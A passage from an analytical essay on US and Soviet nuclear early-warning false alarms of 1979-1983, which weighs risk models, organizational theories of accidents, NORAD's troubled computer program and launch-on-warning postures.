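Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. In their model, a false alarm leads to war only if it reaches a Missile Attack Conference and leaders then decide to launch. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can also reach that stage if officers fail to resolve it in time. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that engineers already use this general approach for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that applying it to deterrence is difficult and needs much more research.

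The difficulty is clear from the inputs. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists them, with their sources:

- **False alarms:** The rates came from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The model applied the same rates to Russia.
- **Crises:** The most likely rate was one in 50 years, counting only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A crisis would last 13 to 30 days.
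- **Decision time:** For land-based missiles aimed at the United States, the best guess was about 20 minutes if leaders acted on one kind of sensor and 15 if they waited for two. For submarine missiles it was about three minutes and zero.
- **The decision to launch:** In a crisis, the model treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. In calmer times, it used one historical case, in 1995, when Russian leaders had to consider whether a Norwegian scientific rocket was an American missile and did not launch.

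The last of these inputs matters a great deal, and it mostly reflects a lack of evidence. The calculation started with all probabilities equally likely and was then adjusted for cases in which nothing had gone wrong. After n harmless cases, this method gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that the next one will end badly. With no cases the average is one half, and with one it is one third, which is the figure used in the model. This means that leaders facing what looked like a serious attack in peacetime would, on average, launch one time in three. Nothing that leaders did in 1979, 1980 or 1983 supports so high a figure, but there is very little evidence about leaders in that position.

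In the preprint of their article, Barrett and colleagues reported these estimates of the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning:

| | Median | Mean | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms can lead to a launch at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They can do so only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of each range is hundreds or thousands of times higher than the bottom, so the range is more informative than any single figure. A yearly risk of 0.9 percent would mean a 28 percent chance of war over 37 years. At 0.02 percent a year, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

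History does not narrow the range much. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war, from 1975 to 2012, would be strong evidence only against a model with an average estimate above about 8 percent a year. They also compared their result with an earlier estimate by Hellman, who put the risk of deterrence failing from any cause at about 1 percent a year. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears, because Barrett and colleagues had used Hellman's work to estimate how often crises occur, and his figure covered deliberate wars as well as accidental ones.

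Their assumption that the Soviet and American warning systems were roughly equivalent is also doubtful, because Oko was so unreliable. But Soviet officers apparently trusted their system less, so it is hard to say whether the differences made the Soviet side more or less dangerous.

In the model, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other was doing so, because leaders would have more time. Reducing the number of false alarms would help less than one might expect, but this is partly an artifact of the method, which treats each harmless alarm as evidence that people will handle the next one correctly. With fewer alarms there is less of this evidence, so the model assigns a higher risk to each one.

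Later work has not settled the matter. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, estimated that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50 percent. That is about 1 percent a year if the risk was constant, but it includes wars that began with a crisis or conventional fighting as well as those caused by accidents and misperceptions. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, described 14 ways a nuclear war could start and collected 60 historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability because people disagree about how close the incidents came to war. This seems more defensible, because although false alarms can be counted, none has led to a launch, so every estimate depends on a guess about how likely that is.

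### Preventable faults and inevitable alarms

The two congressional investigations seem to disagree about what engineering could achieve. The General Accounting Office wrote in 1981 that failures like those of November 1979 and June 1980 "were preventable". Hart and Goldwater had written seven months earlier that future false alerts "will occur" and that the country would have to rely on the people running the system to recognize them.

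Most of the disagreement arises because the auditors distinguished between two kinds of false alarm, while Hart and Goldwater considered every source of error together, including natural phenomena, misinterpreted launches and simple equipment failure. The failures that the auditors called preventable were false attacks generated by NORAD's computers. They wrote that mistaken reports of launches, based on misread objects, could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

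The available evidence partly supports the technical explanation. None of the official accounts for the next few years describes another simulated raid entering the live warning system from a test, or another faulty chip filling warning messages with 2s. But both failures were already rare, so a few years without a repeat are only weak evidence.

Bowsher's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), the General Accounting Office's testimony to Congress, reported that false events were still occurring in September 1985. But six months earlier, Marsh had written that there had been no false alarms since 1980. The two statements probably rest on different definitions. Marsh counted only displays that showed missiles heading for territory the United States defended, and excluded those that officers resolved in the usual way. Bowsher did not define false events or explain their causes.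 His testimony therefore shows that the repairs had not ended false reports, but it does not show that the computers were still generating false attack warnings.

Some of the equipment problems that Bowsher described could have made false alarms harder to recognize. NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from identical information. The Air Force had known this since 1980, but had removed only about half of the differences by 1985. On 3 June 1980, the command posts' screens showed different information, which was one clue that the attack was false. If the screens could also differ during a genuine attack, officers might dismiss a real warning as a computer fault, or become so used to discrepancies that they stopped noticing them.

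NORAD was also still waiting for new computers. In 1982 the Defense Department promised to replace the warning system's computers by 1987, but by 1985 it did not expect the new ones before 1992. The aging 427M was becoming harder to maintain. Its design did not keep different functions separate, so its software was very difficult to change, which would have complicated any further attempt to correct the remaining errors.

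## Did the organizations cause the alarms or contain them?

The 427M was hard to change in 1985 partly because of the computers the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had chosen for it around 1970 and the way they had divided up the work of building it. Those decisions are much of the case for blaming organizations for the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The best evidence in the organizations' favor is that their officers recognized each false attack within minutes. Much of the argument over missile warning has been between two sociological theories about organizations that run dangerous technology.

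### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when there is little slack. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, an American health agency's note on the book, explains that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it starts. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and their effects can spread before anyone understands them.

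"Normal" here means inevitable rather than frequent. *Book Review*, a university web page about the book, quotes Perrow's explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow contrasted these accidents with discrete failures, in which one part breaks and the backups contain the damage. He noticed that manufacturers liked to call an accident discrete, because they could then replace the part and keep the system. He also distrusted backups, because each one creates new connections through which a fault can spread.

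High-reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, where mistakes could be disastrous but serious accidents were rare. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the theory, lists what such organizations seem to need: independent backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, a culture that values safety, constant practice, and learning from near misses. Scott Sagan summarized the theory's claim as being that, with the right design and management, "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies" (quoted in *A Limit to Safety*, a 2023 paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute).

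Perrow was less worried about missile warning than his theory might suggest. According to a summary by the software developer Dan Bricklin, reprinted by the blogger iang (2004) in *Normal Accident Theory*, Perrow used the warning system as an example of independent sensors giving operators plenty of information. By this account, operators in November 1979 suspected a false alarm after two minutes and were certain after six, while preparing a counterstrike against a submarine attack would have taken ten.

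### Sagan's case

Sagan was more pessimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied normal accident theory to American nuclear forces. He summarized the argument in the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*. He argued that nuclear organizations are so complex that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-cause failures, and so tightly coupled that one failure quickly leads to others. Their members also have their own interests to protect, which limits how much they learn from accidents.

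Perrow had written mainly about the structure of systems, and Sagan added more about the people in them. UNESP's *Limites da Segurança*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides on Sagan's book, lists four reasons why Sagan was gloomier than Perrow: the "dark side" of discipline, conflicting interests, obstacles to learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety. Discipline makes people follow safety rules, but it can also encourage secrecy and a loyalty that leads them to hide mistakes. According to the slides, Sagan meant nuclear weapons to be a hard test for normal accident theory. High-reliability theory should do well there, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war and everyone involved wanted to prevent one.

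According to the National Security Archive's summary, he concluded that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. In his view, defense officials avoided admitting this by blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, and they persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He also concluded that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

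Sagan thought the problems came from inherent limits on how safe any organization can be, and he did not accuse the officers of incompetence. The blogger Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his closing verdict that the military had "more success than we should have reasonably expected", though less than people had believed.

The theories lead to different expectations about NORAD:

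| | Normal accident theory, as Sagan applied it | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Create new and hidden ways to fail | Catch errors before they do harm |
| Training | Cannot cover combinations that nobody foresaw | Helps staff recognize a false report quickly |
| After an alarm | Officials blame a part or a person | Staff report the error, find the cause and correct it |

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned a set of field studies into an optimistic theory that the researchers had never proposed. They had described how a few unusual organizations kept accidents rare, at great effort and expense, but had not promised that the same practices would prevent every accident or that most organizations could adopt them. In a rejoinder to Perrow, he and Rochlin also argued that the two bodies of work were complementary. Defenders of the high-reliability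 research also object that normal accident theory is very hard to refute, because an accident confirms it and, if none happens, the theorist can say that one is only a matter of time.

This last objection is a fairer criticism of the general theory than of Sagan, whose claims about safeguards, blame and learning can be checked against documents. Podvig points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that Sagan wrote without the records declassified since. Sagan did have several NORAD papers, which he later gave to the National Security Archive. The newer records, which include Harold Brown's memoranda to President Carter, support some of Sagan's claims and weaken others.

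### How the Air Force built the 427M

The Air Force began the 427M program in 1968, and the General Accounting Office traced most of its later trouble to too many managers and the wrong computers.

In 1969 the Air Force put a program office at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts in charge. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the office or its manager to move to Colorado Springs, near the people who would use the system. Program management moved in 1975, but contract management stayed in Massachusetts. Eight contractors then worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD.

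An Air Force review group reported in 1977 that this arrangement had severely fragmented the program and that efforts to join the separately built segments into one system were inadequate. It recommended a single contracting manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. That summer NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that largely duplicated the company's existing contract with the Massachusetts office. NORAD did not take control of all the contracts until September 1979.

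The computers were a separate problem. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs required NORAD to use the standard machines and software of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which linked American commanders around the world. NORAD protested, at least about the computers that tracked objects in space. The standard software was not designed to process data as it arrived, which is most of what a warning system does. Adapting it cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software budget. The machines also had too little capacity, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely.

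As a result, converting the software took 69 months instead of the usual 12, although buying the equipment took the usual 34. The GAO report *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978) had described these problems and reported cost overruns of more than $100 million. In September 1979 the Air Force nevertheless accepted what GAO later called a "deficient system", which two months later showed officers a false warning of a Soviet attack.

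The Air Force's inspector general reached a similar judgment in September 1980. He reviewed the programs for seven sensors and two command centers and judged only two to be failures, the 427M and the FSS-7, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles. The radar at Mount Hebo that mistook a rocket body for a missile in October 1979 was an FSS-7. The two failed programs were therefore behind three of the four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980. This could be a coincidence, since he was judging cost, schedule and performance, but it suggests that the serious alarms were not spread randomly across the system.

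### Did bad management cause the alarms?

Two official inquiries looked for a connection between the alarms and how the government ran or bought the system. Both reported finding none, but their findings are narrower than that suggests.

Representative Jack Brooks asked the General Accounting Office whether the rules for buying computers had contributed to the alarms. He had a stake in the answer because the rules came from a 1965 law known as the Brooks Act. The auditors could identify "no specific statute, policy, regulation, or directive" that had caused the failures. They blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and missing software checks, and the delays on fragmented management and unsuitable computers.

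This clears the purchasing law of blame. It also treats the delays and the alarms as separate problems, which is hard to accept for November 1979. NORAD was testing the 427M that morning on the system it used for warning, partly because the 427M was years late and partly because funding for a second computer had been refused. If the 427M had been finished in 1976, as planned, less development work would have remained in 1979. NORAD's commander explained in March 1980, in the letter held by the National Security Archive, that he needed a separate test facility to finish the 427M without affecting the operational system.

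The connection is weaker for June 1980. Contractors wrote the communications segment, not NORAD's own programmers, who were struggling with the standard software. Nobody seems to have documented that any particular division of responsibility led to the missing checks. Divided management may still have contributed, because poor coordination tends to produce faults where separately built parts meet, and the June fault was between a minicomputer and a communications line.

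Hart and Goldwater examined a different division, the one among the commands that ran the system. SAC managed the sensors, the Air Force Communications Command managed the communications and electronics, and a third command developed new equipment. NORAD's American component kept the command post and still interpreted the data. The senators found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June alarms, but they considered it bad management that would do harm in the long run. They had concentrated on June, so their finding does not cover November.

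They recommended putting one commander in charge of the system's resources but keeping the judgment about whether an attack was under way separate from the decision about how to respond. Everyone they asked agreed, although there had been little or no formal study of the question. The events of June 1980 offer some support for the separation. SAC, which had bombers to protect, started their engines because of what a display showed, while NORAD, which had none, was reporting that it saw no attack.

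### Safeguards that caused alarms and safeguards that ended them

The June alarms are a good example of Sagan's claim that safeguards create new failures. The filler messages that checked NORAD's lines were a precaution against missing an attack, but a bad chip corrupted them and produced three false alarms. Without those messages, the chip would have had nothing to corrupt until NORAD sent a real warning. The November alarm was similar because it came from a test, and tests are also safeguards, meant to find faults before they matter.

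But redundancy also ended every alarm. In November the direct sensor feeds let officers notice anomalies within a minute, because these feeds shared little with the 427M. The line check, however, used the same equipment and message format as a real warning, so a fault in the check looked exactly like a real warning. Both theories are too general here, because whether a backup helped depended on how much it shared with the system it backed up.

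The system was tightly coupled only as far as the precautionary steps. False counts appeared on SAC's display automatically, SAC's rules then required an alert, and a Threat Assessment Conference set off precautions of its own. On 3 June, the conference's precautions sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post into the air after NORAD had called the data false. The later steps were loosely coupled, because bombers needed a further order to take off and another to attack, and no display could issue either. Perrow's theory explains quite well why a small fault spread as far as the precautions, but it went no further because of this loose coupling.

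Officers also got a great deal of practice, as high-reliability theory recommends, because they interpreted odd sensor data several times a day. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) shows how smoothly they could do it. When the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time. At 9:32 the conference began and the president's airborne command post started to roll. Five minutes later the officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and closed the call. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference, but that holding it was prudent.

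However, nearly all of this practice was with real detections, and NORAD had kept no records of the rare cases in which computers produced false data. The lack of records was a serious failure by high-reliability theory's own standards, because NORAD could not study near misses it had not recorded.

Engineers have also objected to the theory. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that its conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long insisted that reliability differs from safety, because a part can work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident. SAC's duty controller was reliable in this sense on 3 June. He followed his instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, and did so in under two minutes, but within ten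 days the military was changing those instructions.

Leveson's explanation for the lack of disasters does not fit NORAD very well either. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), she wrote that none of the false alarms had led to a loss "mostly because of the very conservative engineering approach" to designing nuclear command systems. That may be true of nuclear weapons, and the separate sensor feeds were conservative in this sense. But the 427M was late, ran on unsuitable machines, and sent out attack warnings without standard error checks. An earlier version of the paper, the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, fits NORAD better. In it, she argued that major losses come at least as much from social and organizational factors as from technical ones.

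### Checklists and judgment

Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers relied too much on checklists. They thought a checklist would be essential in a real attack, because people under great pressure need procedures worked out beforehand. But they doubted that anyone could write one for every situation, and they asked, without answering, whether training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using sound judgment. When they reported, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was still analyzing the 427M's procedures and how its operators interacted with the machines.

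Perrow thought, on theoretical grounds, that no balance would be satisfactory. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, because the trouble may be something nobody has seen before. If the system is also tightly coupled, the same operators must carry out rehearsed steps immediately, because there is no time to investigate. The high-reliability researchers replied, in effect, that some organizations manage both. They had seen aircraft carrier crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine work and defer to whoever knew most when things became hectic.

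The warning officers helped cause the alarms as well as contain them. In October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer was right to hold the alert at a lower level than Odom thought the rules required. The officer who upgraded the call on 3 June 1980, after NORAD had assessed the data as false, is harder to judge. Podvig suspects he was following a checklist, in which case procedure overrode judgment. The senators believed he wanted to bring the incident to a clear end. That would have been reasonable, and the fault would then lie in a procedure that launched an aircraft whenever such a call took place.

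The official fact sheet on the incident avoided this problem by treating obedience and good performance as the same thing. Written the next day, before anyone knew what had caused the alarm, it stated that command center personnel had "performed well and in accordance with established directives" (National Security Archive).

The best remedy was to write experienced officers' judgment into the rules, as SAC did when it told its controller to check the direct sensor data first. Experienced officers already did this. Under the new rule, an inexperienced or frightened officer would do it too, without having to defy his instructions.

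### How much luck was involved?

Sagan's warning about coincidences is hard to test, because no missile test or crisis coincided with the worst alarms. NORAD's conference figures give a rough idea of how likely an unrelated detection was.

In 1980 NORAD held 149 display conferences about possible threats. If they were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one starting during the 33 minutes of the 3 June alarm was 149 × 33 ÷ 525,600, or a little under 1 percent. For the eight-minute alarm in 1979, at that year's rate, the chance was about 0.1 percent. Either alarm was therefore unlikely to coincide with an event that looked threatening.

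The sensors were much more likely to detect something harmless. NORAD also held 3,815 routine conferences in 1980. By the same reasoning, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would begin during a 33-minute alarm. Some of these calls were only about technicians moving equipment, so the chance of a detection was lower. But on 3 June officers relied partly on the sensors showing nothing at all. A harmless launch in the Soviet Union would have forced them to work out whether it was connected with the missiles on SAC's screen. They would probably have managed, since such launches were routine, but it would have taken longer.

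An alarm could coincide with a crisis much more easily, because a crisis lasts for days or weeks.

The officials claimed more than this record can support. Brzezinski told Carter in a covering note that the November alarm had "vindicated" the warning system. Brown's memorandum, which Odom and colleagues passed on, was more careful. He found "considerable reassurance" in how people had behaved and argued that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously, but he also wrote that mistakes had been made and that the 427M still had bugs.

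Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the June alarms. They denied that the United States had in any way been close to nuclear war, arguing that the people in the warning system had corrected the errors of its electronics. This account of what happened is well supported, because no one prepared to launch a weapon and the president was never brought onto a call, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in another false alarm.

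Brown went further on 13 June 1980, when he suggested to Carter how to answer questions about the alarms. He was confident that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and wrote that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information (Brown). By then officers had correctly resolved all six Threat Assessment Conferences since 1977. But even if they had been likely to make a disastrous mistake in one such case out of ten, they would still have had a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of a perfect record. UNIDIR illustrates the general problem of judging safety from past experience with the Thanksgiving turkey, which is fed every day until it is killed in late November.

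### "Brutally honest internally"

Brown was franker about the computers in private. On 7 June 1980 he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", and that "while we will be brutally honest internally", the Pentagon had to make its repairs with as little publicity as possible (Department of Defense). He worried that repeated incidents would weaken American confidence in the command system or change the Soviet Union's view of it.

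The documents bear out the first half of this promise rather well, and here the newer records count against Sagan's argument. Brown told Carter about the repair that had failed on 6 June and the suspect circuit that did not fail again in tests. He also warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, so he evidently did not think the system foolproof.

Sagan's charge that officials blamed a chip or an operator is only partly right. Press briefings did encourage the wrong-tape story, and DeLauer blamed the chip in front of Congress. But the State Department denied that an operator had made an error in November, and according to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip in June. The repairs also went well beyond replacing a part.

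Other officials were less alert to the problem than Brown. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman of the State Department wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The tests of March 1980, in which simulated data was again mistaken for real data, gave some support to his concern. In his report on the tests, which is in the file from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Perry proposed changes "to correct the two specific errors", though he also asked for further recommendations.

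The organizations showed more sign of learning to handle false alarms than of learning to prevent them. NORAD's fighters and the president's command aircraft took off in November but stayed on the ground in June, and officers resolved the 6 June alarm without a Threat Assessment Conference.

Minimizing publicity had a drawback, because outsiders asked some of the most useful questions. The senators noticed the confusion that the official fact sheet had left out, and the General Accounting Office pointed out the missing software checks. Neither would have investigated if the incidents had stayed secret, as the alarm of 28 May did for decades. There were good reasons to classify details of the warning system, but secrecy also protected the organizations from scrutiny by people with no interest in defending them.

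Outside attention did not last. Congress recommended quarterly reports on the system's modernization, but in 1985 GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. GAO's 1991 report, *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated*, found that the Air Force was again postponing requirements for the replacement system to stay within its near-term budget and schedule, and that a complete system would cost at least $360 million more than Congress had been told. The report's summary adds that the Pentagon had increased its oversight but had still not appointed one manager accountable for the whole system, though the Air Force's review group had asked for a single contracting manager in 1977.

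## Did the deterrence posture turn errors into dangers?

Structural explanations of the danger start with how little time a president had to decide. Better management could have made NORAD's computers more reliable but could not have lengthened that time. If a first strike could destroy a country's missiles and command posts, its government has a reason to launch early, and the precautions it takes can look to the other side like preparations for an attack.

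Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analyzed the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

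This fear matters only if shooting first is an advantage, and a simple calculation shows how the advantage changes what an alarm means. Let p be the chance, in a government's view, that a reported attack is real. Let L be the extra loss it expects from waiting if the attack is real, and W the loss from starting a war by mistake if it is not. Launching looks better than waiting only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + L)

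Suppose W is 100, an invented figure. If nearly all of a country's forces would survive an attack, L might be 1, and the government would have to be 99 percent sure of an attack before launching. If the country would lose most of its forces and the means to command them by waiting, L might be 100, and 50 percent would be enough. The warning system is the same in both cases. In the earlier worked example, the probability of an attack was 93 percent when two sensors agreed in a crisis, which would justify a launch in the second case but not in the first.

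Engineers raised L by making missiles more accurate. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, uses a standard formula for a warhead's accuracy, from which the chance of destroying a missile silo follows:

P(silo destroyed) = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo, and CEP is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Podvig puts R at about 380 meters for a large Soviet warhead. A missile with a CEP of 400 meters has about a 47 percent chance of destroying the silo. With the same warhead, cutting the CEP to 220 meters raises the chance to 87 percent.

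L also depends on what a government wants its missiles to do. A government loses a lot by waiting if it plans to destroy enemy missiles and headquarters quickly, but much less if it needs only enough surviving weapons to make an attack not worthwhile.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a Lawfare article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, uses a more general term for this type of danger, "structural risk". It distinguishes structural risk from accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and from misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. People who think only about accidents and misuse tend to look at the last step before the harm, rather than the incentives that a technology created earlier. The chip failure of June 1980 was an accident in this sense, but the rule that sent bomber crews to start their engines was structural, because it was a response to submarine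 missiles that could reach their runways within minutes.

Almost any failure can be traced to some underlying structure, so the claim that the deterrence posture made these errors dangerous needs more specific support. It depends on what each government had planned to do if it received a warning.

### Prompt launch in the American war plan

American officials had argued about launch on warning for two decades before the false alarms. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in 1968 SAC planners considered a Soviet "pindown" attack, in which submarine-launched missiles would explode above the Minuteman fields to keep the Minutemen from launching. The planners thought launch on warning was the best military answer but politically unacceptable. A year later, President Nixon's staff wanted to dismiss it in public as "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial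 reports from one type of long-range radar were false. Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but feared that the country might be forced into it if its missiles became vulnerable.

By 1975 senior officials saw an advantage in leaving the question open. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, told colleagues that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviet Union. The Pentagon considered demonstrating the capability by launching a test missile in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy secretary of defense canceled the plan.

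Carter's officials studied the matter more closely in a 1978 Pentagon paper on launch under attack, in the American sense. The paper concluded that the capability might strengthen deterrence but was no substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. It would require the president and all his potential successors to understand the warning system thoroughly, and authority to pass quickly to a successor if communication with the president failed. The analysts accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but wrote that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." There was some reason to worry about how a president would behave under such pressure. According to the National Security Archive, Carter may have authorized a simulated launch in the rehearsal of October 1977.

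Harold Brown supported the option anyway, as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. It entered the nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before test data appeared on NORAD's screens as incoming missiles. At first it used only Minuteman missiles.

Odom objected two days later, in the same memorandum that described his early-morning call about a missile off Oregon. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He also thought planners had barely considered the targets, which were some conventional military sites and "empty Soviet silos". If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first wave could destroy the American warheads that followed. Odom wanted Brzezinski to have the option withdrawn, but the memorandum probably went no further than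 Brzezinski.

The November alarm partly supported his first objection, since the computers were wrong but the satellites helped expose the error. His objection to the targets was stronger, because it applied even if the warning was correct. Missiles aimed at empty silos would do little to limit damage to the United States and could provoke a larger Soviet attack.

Neither Carter nor Reagan made launch on warning official policy. In Presidential Directive 59 (July 1980), Carter asked for it only as a set of preplanned options. In National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13) of 1981, Reagan said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". But he also wanted to leave Soviet planners in "strong uncertainty" about the American response, and bombers were to be ready to take off on warning.

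This uncertainty was a reasonable way to deter an attack, but to make it believable, missiles had to stay ready and crews had to practice. As a result, crews could also launch quickly during a false alarm.

Bruce Blair thought that American planners had gone further toward launch on warning than their presidents' directives suggest. As a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 he practiced it "a hundred times", and he recalled that the whole force and its command system were "geared to this timing". The war plan required missiles to hit certain targets urgently, which they could not do if they were destroyed first. SAC persuaded Brown that an attack by Minuteman alone would not meet the plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the launch-on-warning option. Blair argued that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that a nuclear attack was in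 progress or had already occurred (National Security Archive).

His evidence about planning and training is good, but it cannot show what a president would have decided. Some of it is also unavailable, because the Pentagon classified one of his studies so highly that the Archive has been unable to find it. The Pentagon's 1981 study of an attack on the command system rated the chance of reliably carrying out a launch under attack as "extremely low", which complicates his claim. Both findings could be right if planners had come to depend on a launch that the command system probably could not carry out. That would have been bad, because an option that works only if the president decides almost at once puts pressure on him to do so.

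Nobody got near this point in 1979 or 1980. The structural explanation accounts well for why bomber crews started their engines and command aircraft took off, since both were protecting something vulnerable. It predicts that the danger would have been greater if an alarm had reached the president, but none did.

### Would Moscow have launched in 1983?

Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would not have fired on a satellite warning even if Petrov had confirmed it, contrary to the usual account of his alarm. In the late 1960s, he writes, Soviet missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission rejected launch on warning and recommended ride-out, which Soviet planners called a deep second strike. The military hardened its silos and built a command system that could send orders after nuclear explosions (Podvig).

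American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could wait without losing its missile force. Geography also made launching early harder. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its territory, so it detected missiles later in flight. Podvig calculated that, with the forces of the mid-2000s, American commanders would usually have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before impact. Russian commanders might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before, and in some cases 10. Russian satellites also could not detect submarine missiles launched from the Pacific.

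As Podvig reconstructs it, a Soviet launch would have taken several steps:

1. An alarm passed up the chain of command to the General Staff, along with each command post's assessment.
2. If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they issued the preliminary command. This made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but launched nothing.
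4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decided whether to retaliate. They might have chosen not to after a single explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident.

Petrov's alarm apparently never got beyond the first step. If everyone above him had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command and then waited for explosions that never came. Podvig wrote in 2022, on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, that "nobody would have launched anything" based on a warning alone.

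Two other pieces of evidence support him. A Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 American targets, so L in the earlier calculation was small. Officers also seem to have been willing to doubt their machines. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

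Blair disagreed about the posture, arguing that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Some Soviet officials had talked that way for years. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed Moscow's institute for American studies, told an American official that neither country would wait out an attack and that each "would simply empty out its silos". The chief Soviet arms negotiator made a similar point in 1970. Under Carter, American intelligence reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

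None of this settles the question, because Arbatov and the negotiator had the same reason as Scowcroft to make the other side think the silos would be empty. Missiles that launch quickly are also useful under either posture. Podvig told the Archive that a Soviet missile that had withstood a nearby nuclear explosion could launch in two and a half to three minutes, including a 90-second pause after the blast.

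Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile forces officer, later joined Blair in campaigning to take missiles off alert, so people often count him on Blair's side. But his book *C3* (2003) is also Podvig's main source for the preliminary command and the wait for explosions. A person could accept Podvig's account of the procedure and still think the procedure is too dangerous to rely on.

*The Dead Hand*, by the journalist David Hoffman, describes a different risk. Perimeter, a backup system, could send launch orders by radio from rockets flying over the country. It allowed a few officers in a bunker to order retaliation if the leaders had given permission in advance, contact with them had been lost and nuclear weapons had exploded. Blair was uneasy that so few people and so much automation controlled a launch. Soviet planners also discussed making the system fully automatic, but Podvig found that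 it never operated that way. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch early, because leaders could wait if they expected someone to retaliate after their deaths. It went into service only after 1983, so it has little bearing on Petrov's alarm.

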